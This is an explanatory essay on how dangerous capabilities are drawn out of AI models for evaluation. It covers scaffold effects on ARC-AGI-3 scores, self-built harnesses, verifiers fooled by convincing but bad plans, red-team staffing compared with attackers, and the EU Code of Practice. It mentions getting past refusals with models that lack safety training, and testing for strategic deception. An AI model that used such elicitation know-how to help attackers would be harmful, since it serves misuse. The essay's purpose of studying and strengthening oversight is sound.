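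In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds. The standard scaffold let the model write notes to itself and carry them forward. The other used OpenAI's features for managing context (the information available to a model as it works). These features kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work. The table gives the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

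| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different reasoning settings. When the setting is the same, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. With reasoning turned off, Astra still scored 34 points more in OpenAI's set-up than at maximum effort in the standard one. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

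Someone might know to make this change from OpenAI's work on an earlier model. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI staff describe how they investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor play by reading its attempts. They noticed that the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also deleted the oldest moves when the record grew too long.

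OpenAI had trained Sol to work with its earlier reasoning available and with summaries of long conversations. Restoring these conditions raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Much of the original failure was therefore spurious by METR's definitions.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says any developer can use these features because OpenAI documents them. An evaluator therefore didn't need to write sophisticated software, but did need either to know how the model was meant to run or to recognise from its attempts that something was wrong. Both are elicitation skills, and neither depended on knowledge of puzzle games here.

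A developer's staff have an advantage here because they know how they trained the model. But the developer's software doesn't suit every test, as METR found with OpenAI's Codex scaffold.

### Why ARC Prize uses the lower score for comparisons

ARC Prize treats the standard scaffold as the like-for-like test because it gives models from every provider the same minimal interface. Each model must decide what to remember, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. It uses the other scaffold to measure how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it, and that score is also valid.

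Comparing scores from different scaffolds can greatly exaggerate progress. The Next Web found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% on that scaffold, which is still a very large improvement.

The same scaffold can disadvantage some models more than others. If the scaffold discards earlier reasoning, performance may drop more for a model trained to rely on that reasoning than for one trained to write detailed notes. The standard score fairly compares how models perform in that set-up, but they could rank differently if each had a scaffold that suited it. For a question about dangerous capability, the higher score is more relevant.

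ARC Prize also wants to avoid giving a model credit for its engineers' ideas about a particular game. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made scaffold but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The scaffold's builders had worked on strategies for known games. OpenAI's context management contains no game strategies, so Astra still had to work out the rules for itself.

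### Can models build their own scaffolds?

Astra can do some of a scaffold engineer's work. When ARC Prize tested it and let it run code, it built tools for each game, including planners and search programs. In one maze game, it added tools as it encountered guards and moving patrols.

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested this ability more systematically. They had models build complete scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3 and revise them twice, using results from five of the public games. They then tested every version on 20 other games. Nobody edited the scaffolds or gave advice between versions. The study covered nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, with three independent attempts at each.

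The finished scaffolds ranged from useless to nearly perfect. Across all 27 attempts, two rounds of revision raised the average score by 8.4 points on the five games the models learned from, but by only 2.8 points on the others. The 95% interval for the 2.8-point gain was −1.4 to 7.4, so the revisions may not have helped on the other games at all.

The models also never kept an existing scaffold, even when the new one was worse. When the researchers instead picked the version that scored best on the five learning games, the average gain on the other games rose to 4.5 points. They chose this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test, but it suggests that a simple check on whether to accept a change could be as valuable as the ability to propose one.

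For some models, scaffolds developed under human direction did much better than those the models built themselves. Claude Opus 5's self-built scaffolds averaged about 40% after two revisions, while a human-directed system using the same model reached 100% on all 25 public games. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of human guidance, because the human-directed system also kept a fuller record of each game, made many more calls to the model and used the whole public set to choose its approach.

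Astra's own scaffolds scored between 92.6% and 97.6%, leaving little room for human engineers to improve them. On these games, human direction may help a weaker model a lot but a stronger one very little. An easy benchmark can make elicitors look unnecessary even when they would matter on a harder task.

### Automated search needs a reliable measure of success

An automated elicitor can try far more changes than a person, but it needs a way to tell which ones helped. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested this on 89 command-line tasks. When a model revised its scaffold without knowing whether its attempts had succeeded, the average score across three models went from 68.2% to 67.4%. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%, though that is only about five tasks. Simply making five attempts and letting the model choose the best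 raised the average to 72.3%.

Automatically testing each answer improved the results, but revising the scaffold still didn't beat repeated attempts with a fixed one. With five attempts at each task, the models solved 82% of tasks using the fixed scaffold and 79% while revising it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent benefit of automated revision came from having more tries. A fair comparison should therefore give both methods the same number of attempts and the same feedback.

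Revising the scaffold was more successful on long games. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the scaffold for each game gave scores 80% higher than keeping it fixed and repeatedly revising the solution. The researchers suggest that games suit scaffold revision because they are difficult, have unfamiliar rules and give detailed feedback.

Hacking tasks can have similar advantages, since a program can confirm success and failed commands often provide clues about what to change. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li et al., 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its scaffold after failed attempts. The agent reportedly solved targets that repeated attempts with a fixed scaffold could not, even when those attempts had 16 times the budget.

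A laboratory plan may have no such check. Suppose an automated search writes 1,000 plans for purifying the dye from the earlier examples, and 50 of them would work. A checking program approves 95% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones. It approves about 48 good plans and 95 bad ones, so about a third of the approved plans work.

The search may then start producing plans that are more convincing but no better. If the checker starts approving 30% of the bad plans, the overall pass rate rises from 14% to 33%. There are still 50 working plans, but now only one in seven approved plans works. An evaluator who looked only at the pass rate would think the model had become more than twice as capable.

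Real experiments would solve this problem, but they are slow. EVOHUNT learned from 813 cases. If each case were a week-long experiment, a laboratory running ten at a time would need about 81 weeks to run them all once. Specialists could speed up the search by writing tests for parts of the plan, such as whether a solvent destroys the dye. People without the specialists' knowledge could then reuse those tests, but the tests would catch only the mistakes the specialists had anticipated.

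## Are evaluation teams staffed and given time to match plausible adversaries?

Attackers can use automated search and copied playbooks as easily as evaluators can. If a developer's team is at least as able as the attackers and can't get a dangerous capability out of a model, the attackers will probably fail too.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, treats a red team as a stand-in for the untrusted people who will later use the model. The team's results set an upper limit on what those people can do with it if the team is at least as dangerous as they are. Redwood thinks this condition is fairly simple to assess by comparing the two groups' labour and skills. In its hypothetical example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors outnumber all the likely terrorists combined,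 and each is probably more skilled.

### Five conditions

Most of the comparison between an evaluation team and an attacker is about labour and skill, but an attacker can also have more money, freer access to the model or more chances to succeed by luck.

| What the evaluators need to match | How they can fall short |
|---|---|
| Skill | A team of engineers stands in for attackers who include a trained chemist |
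| Time | Testing ends at release, and attackers carry on for years |
| Money | The team stops at 2.5 million tokens per task, and attackers pay for 50 million |
| Access | Outside testers can only send prompts, while attackers fine-tune a copy of the model |
| Number of independent attempts | One team tries one approach, and dozens of attackers try others |

The last condition explains why Redwood compares its contractors with the whole pool of terrorists and not with a typical one. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability, and each of 20 attackers, working separately, has a 5% chance of bringing it out. The chance that at least one succeeds is

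1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 0.64

An evaluation team with a 50% chance of finding the capability is ten times as likely to succeed as any one attacker, but there is still a 32% chance that the team misses it and at least one attacker finds it. Three separate teams of the same quality would all miss it only one time in eight, which cuts that chance to 8%.

These figures hold only if the attempts are independent. Attackers who all copy one published technique will tend to succeed or fail together, and so will evaluation teams with the same training and tools. The chance that at least one succeeds may then be only slightly higher with twenty attackers than with one, or with three evaluation teams than with one.

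Elicitation methods also improve after an evaluation ends. Redwood concedes that no red team is more competent than the entire open-source community, which keeps publishing better scaffolds and fine-tuning methods. It argues that the red team can keep up by reading the same publications as a lone attacker, but this holds only while the team is still working. A team that had finished testing GPT-5.4 before EVOHUNT's playbook existed would have had no reason to expect the jump in working exploits that the playbook brought.

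Redwood therefore recommends repeating evaluations as methods advance. If a later evaluation gives a worse result, a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can restrict access, but one that has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't take them back.

### Amateurs and states

Plausible adversaries range from many people who aren't very capable to a few organisations with enormous resources. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can likely outperform amateurs, who lack money and expertise, but might not match states. They add that outsiders can't easily work out what the most capable state could do, because that information is classified. An evaluator who claims to match such a state is therefore guessing what it can do.

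They also require the evaluators to consider every route by which an attacker could cause harm. Even a skilled team won't test a route it never thinks of, and spending more hours on the same tasks doesn't help with this.

Evaluators can make up some of the difference with access that attackers lack, such as fine-tuning or a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart note that this advantage lasts only while the weights stay secret. Anyone who stole the weights would have the same access as the evaluators and no deadline. They cite experts who believed in 2024 that a determined state could steal the weights of leading models, which would let the most capable adversaries match evaluators in access too.

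One reason to worry less about states is that they might not need the model. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a sophisticated organisation may find it easier to pursue its aims directly, unless the model offers new abilities, large savings or attacks on a new scale. That exception now looks important for hacking, because a search like Anthropic's with Mythos Preview, at under $20,000, would interest even an organisation with its own skilled hackers.

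### The EU's rules on skill, resources and time

The European Union's AI Act places safety duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

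The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to at least match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in their risk scenarios. Signatories' elicitation must also be at least state of the art, which the chapter defines as going beyond accepted best practice, and must match the tools and scaffolds they expect people to use with the model.

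Developers write those scenarios themselves. A scenario with only novices sets a lower standard than one that includes a trained biologist, although the state-of-the-art requirement applies to both. Matching a single actor is also a lower standard than matching all of them together, as the example of 20 attackers shows. The Code partly allows for this by requiring a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation.

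For the evaluation team, Samwald and colleagues ask for a combination of technical expertise and knowledge of the risk in question. They give three indicative qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
- having designed or developed an evaluation method for the risk that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used
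- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

The developer must also give the team adequate access, information, computing budget, staff and engineering support. This support includes help finding and fixing software bugs and refusals that make the model look less capable than it is, which METR would call spurious failures. Evaluators need enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

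Twenty business days is longer than the one to two weeks METR usually needs to run its existing tasks on a new model, but too short for an eight-week laboratory trial like Active Site's. The wording allows for longer periods, but a developer in a hurry to release a model has a reason to choose tests that fit into four weeks.

The Code requires "adequate" staffing but sets no minimum number of people, and a developer that hires outside evaluators may rely on those evaluators' assurance that staffing is adequate. Signatories generally have to test the model themselves and also appoint independent outside evaluators. If they can't find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, they may go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty. They can also skip outside evaluation for a model that is similar to, or safer than,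 one already judged safe.

### Ten attackers and four evaluators

Elsewhere in the chapter, Samwald and colleagues describe a "non-state external threat" roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The group has major cyberattack infrastructure but no existing access to its target. If "several months" means three, or 12 weeks of 40 hours, the ten professionals would work 4,800 hours in total.

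The table compares it with four evaluators who get the 20 business days in the Code's example. The team of four and the four weeks given to Redwood's contractors are both assumptions.

| Group | People | Weeks | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers in the Code's security profile | 10 | 12 | 4,800 |
| Small evaluation team | 4 | 4 | 640 |
| Evaluation team large enough to match the attackers in four weeks | 30 | 4 | 4,800 |
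| Redwood's hypothetical red team | 100 | 4 | 16,000 |

The attackers have 7.5 times as many hours as the small team. Their budget is about €208 an hour if they spend all of it on labour. At that rate, 640 hours would cost about €133,000.

This comparison uses a profile written for model security. Under the Code, developers must say which threat actors their security measures protect against, and they must include this group. The profile describes people trying to steal a model, not people using one, and it doesn't set how many evaluators a developer must hire. Still, it is a rare official description of a capable private attacker that includes people, time and money.

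Total hours are also a poor measure of elicitation, because both attackers and evaluators have other work to do. Suppose a group planning an attack spends a tenth of its time, or 480 hours, getting useful work out of the model. If evaluators spend half of their 640 hours building tests and analysing results, they have only 320 hours for elicitation, which is still fewer than the attackers have.

Access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse could restore the evaluators' advantage. If the attackers lose half of their 480 hours to refusals, they have 240 productive hours, while the evaluators can use all 320 of theirs. These figures are invented, and small changes in them would reverse the answer, so a reader would need to know how many hours a team spent on elicitation, and with what access, to judge whether it did enough.

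Teams with the same total hours can differ in what they can achieve. Thirty evaluators working for four weeks can try many approaches at once, but they can't run an experiment that takes two months. Ten attackers with the right specialist could get further than 30 evaluators without one. In Palisade's first contest, the longest reported development time led only to a tie.

### What companies disclose

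In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, compared eight AI companies' practices with the Code. The institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) draws partly on the companies' own survey answers. It contains no information about outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, so the table covers the other five companies.

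| Company and model | Longest continuous access for an outside evaluator | Fullest access reported | Outside evaluators named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not given | Pre-release version | AISI and Apollo Research |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Over 2 and up to 3 weeks | Version without safety training or filters | Nine organisations |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Over 3 and up to 5 weeks | Prompts only, with safety filters off | None |
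| xAI, Grok-4 | Over 5 weeks | Version without safety training or filters | None |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not given | Version without safety training or filters | A Chinese government-affiliated academy |

OpenAI's longest testing window was shorter than the four working weeks in the Code's example, xAI's was longer, and Google DeepMind's may have been either. These are the longest periods any outside evaluator had, so others may have had much less time. Some of this testing may have taken place before the Code came out in July 2025, so a short window doesn't show that a company broke its commitments.

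Four full-time evaluators have 480 hours in three weeks. Nine organisations with four evaluators each would have 4,320 hours, close to the 4,800 in the security profile, but only some of those hours would be comparable with a cyberattacker's, because OpenAI's outside evaluators divided the work by subject. For example, SecureBio tested for biological risks, Pattern Labs tested hacking ability and Apollo Research looked for deception.

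Anthropic's two named evaluators both looked for misaligned behaviour such as strategic deception rather than misuse, and testing for that doesn't involve standing in for a human attacker. Anthropic may have used other specialists who aren't named in the comparison.

Evaluators' access varied widely, which matters as much as the dates. An outside evaluator of Gemini 2.5 Pro could turn off the filters, but the model still had its ordinary safety training. Google DeepMind and xAI also capped the number of requests, though at higher levels than for ordinary customers, while Z.ai reported no such limit. A cap can stop even a large team from making hundreds of attempts in parallel.

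A companion table from the Future of Life Institute shows what developers choose to report about their elicitation techniques. Anthropic described changing its prompts after analysing failures. Google DeepMind reported between 10 and 50 attempts in its hacking tests. OpenAI listed several techniques but didn't specify in its system card which evaluations had used each one. The table has no information on elicitation for the other five companies.

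Neither table shows how many people did the work, what they knew or how many hours they spent. The Institute compared companies under headings taken from the Code, so some companies may have published details that the Institute didn't include.

Developers have since published more about some kinds of test. Details in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 imply that each pair in the crop-protection exercise had 32 person-hours if both members worked throughout, or 5% of the 640 in the example above. The card doesn't give the number of people or hours for the expert red-teaming in biology and chemistry, which is a closer stand-in for an attacker. METR gives the usual length of its evaluations in weeks, which doesn't show how many people were working.

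### Do credentials show that a team is good enough?

In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft objected to detailed qualifications for assessors. It argued that requirements such as a PhD favour one type of assessor, and that there is no agreed standard for measuring whether assessors are ready. It added that in large companies, research teams may design evaluations that security engineers then run, so no single profile fits everyone involved. Microsoft wanted the criteria to be optional until verifiable standards exist. Its German company sent the paper to Germany's economy ministry in April 2025, according to the German Bundestag's lobbying-register entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025).

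The final text calls its qualifications "indicative" and accepts equivalent experience or three years in the field, so a security engineer without a degree can qualify. The objection still has some force, because people can meet the criteria without having shown that they can get good work from a current model. A virologist with a PhD meets the first criterion even with no experience of language models, and someone who designed a well-known test in 2023 meets the second even if they have never worked with an agent. In the university hacking contest, players' success depended heavily on their experience with AI.

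Microsoft also had an interest in the outcome, since the rules would apply to its own models. Without criteria, the EU's AI Office, which oversees the Act for these models, would have little basis for questioning a developer that described its team as adequate. A practical test would answer the objection better than removing the list. For instance, a team could show its elicitation skill by recovering a known ability from a password-locked model, whatever degrees its members had. Its subject knowledge would need a separate check, because this test wouldn't show whether a tester can recognise a dangerous answer in virology.

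### Are there enough specialists?

Microsoft's paper also argues that outside evaluation should be optional because few expert assessors exist for these risks, but it gives no count. The 2025 comparison weakly suggests that the pool is small, since AISI and Apollo Research tested both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But companies might also return to the same evaluators because they already trust them, or because agreeing on security and confidentiality with a new one takes time.

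Specialists could become harder to find as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, make this argument about the people who write test questions. In their model, a question is most useful when its difficulty is close to what the best AI systems can do. Easier ones no longer separate good systems from better ones, so test writers have to keep producing harder questions, and fewer people can write them. If C(θ) is the cost of a question of difficulty θ, they assume that

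C′(θ) > 0 and C″(θ) > 0

so harder questions cost more, and each further increase in difficulty adds more to the cost than the last. The conclusion that tests become ever more expensive follows from this assumption. The model doesn't measure how fast costs are rising or how many suitable experts there are. Esposito and Zhang also use data on more than a thousand professionals from micro1, a labour platform, to document higher pay for this kind of judgement. High pay is consistent with a shortage, but it doesn't show how many evaluations go short of specialists.

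The shortage could be milder or more severe for elicitors than for question writers. It may be milder because a chemist can help an engineer with dozens of dye plans without inventing a new test, and one good playbook can serve many teams. But someone has to elicit each new model afresh, while a written question can be reused until it becomes too easy for models.

Another part of the argument probably applies to elicitation too. A company that pays for a better test gets only some of the benefit, because regulators, competitors and the public also learn from the result. Suppose an extra hour of a specialist's time costs $200 and produces information worth $500 to society, of which the company gets 30%, or $150. The company won't pay for the hour, although society would be $300 better off if it did. A developer may therefore understaff its evaluations even when specialists are available, and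 making more specialists available wouldn't solve that problem.

### What a report should state about its team

The Code already requires developers to give the AI Office a description of the access and other resources that their evaluation teams received, and of how they elicited the model. But developers have to publish only a summary, and only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. The summary must describe the results and the safety and security measures at a high level, but it need not describe the evaluation team.

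A useful public description could be short. This invented entry is for a test of the dye-planning agent.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Adversary the team stands in for | A trained chemist with a commercial agent and $5,000 to spend on it |
| People | Two engineers and one chemist |
| Relevant experience | The chemist has purified dyes for ten years but is new to agents; one engineer has tested four earlier models |
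| Working time | 360 hours, of which 150 went on building tasks, 130 on elicitation and 80 on reading failed runs |
| Access | 15 working days with a version that had no safety training, but no fine-tuning |
| Computing budget | 10 million tokens per attempt and six attempts per task |
| Independent attempts | One team, with no second team trying to beat its score |
| Work left undone | Two ideas for better tools |

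Together, the engineers and the chemist have broader skills than the adversary they stand in for. But the adversary could spend more than 130 hours with the agent over a few months of evenings, and might try the two ideas the team never tried. A reader who saw only a score and a list of techniques could not have raised either point.

Companies can start from the sample safety framework from METR (2025), which has separate sections on qualified evaluation teams and on resources. They can give these details without naming anyone, which is important because specialists in weapons-related subjects may not want their work on dangerous models to be public. The hours spent on elicitation would be especially easy to add, since contractors usually bill for their time.
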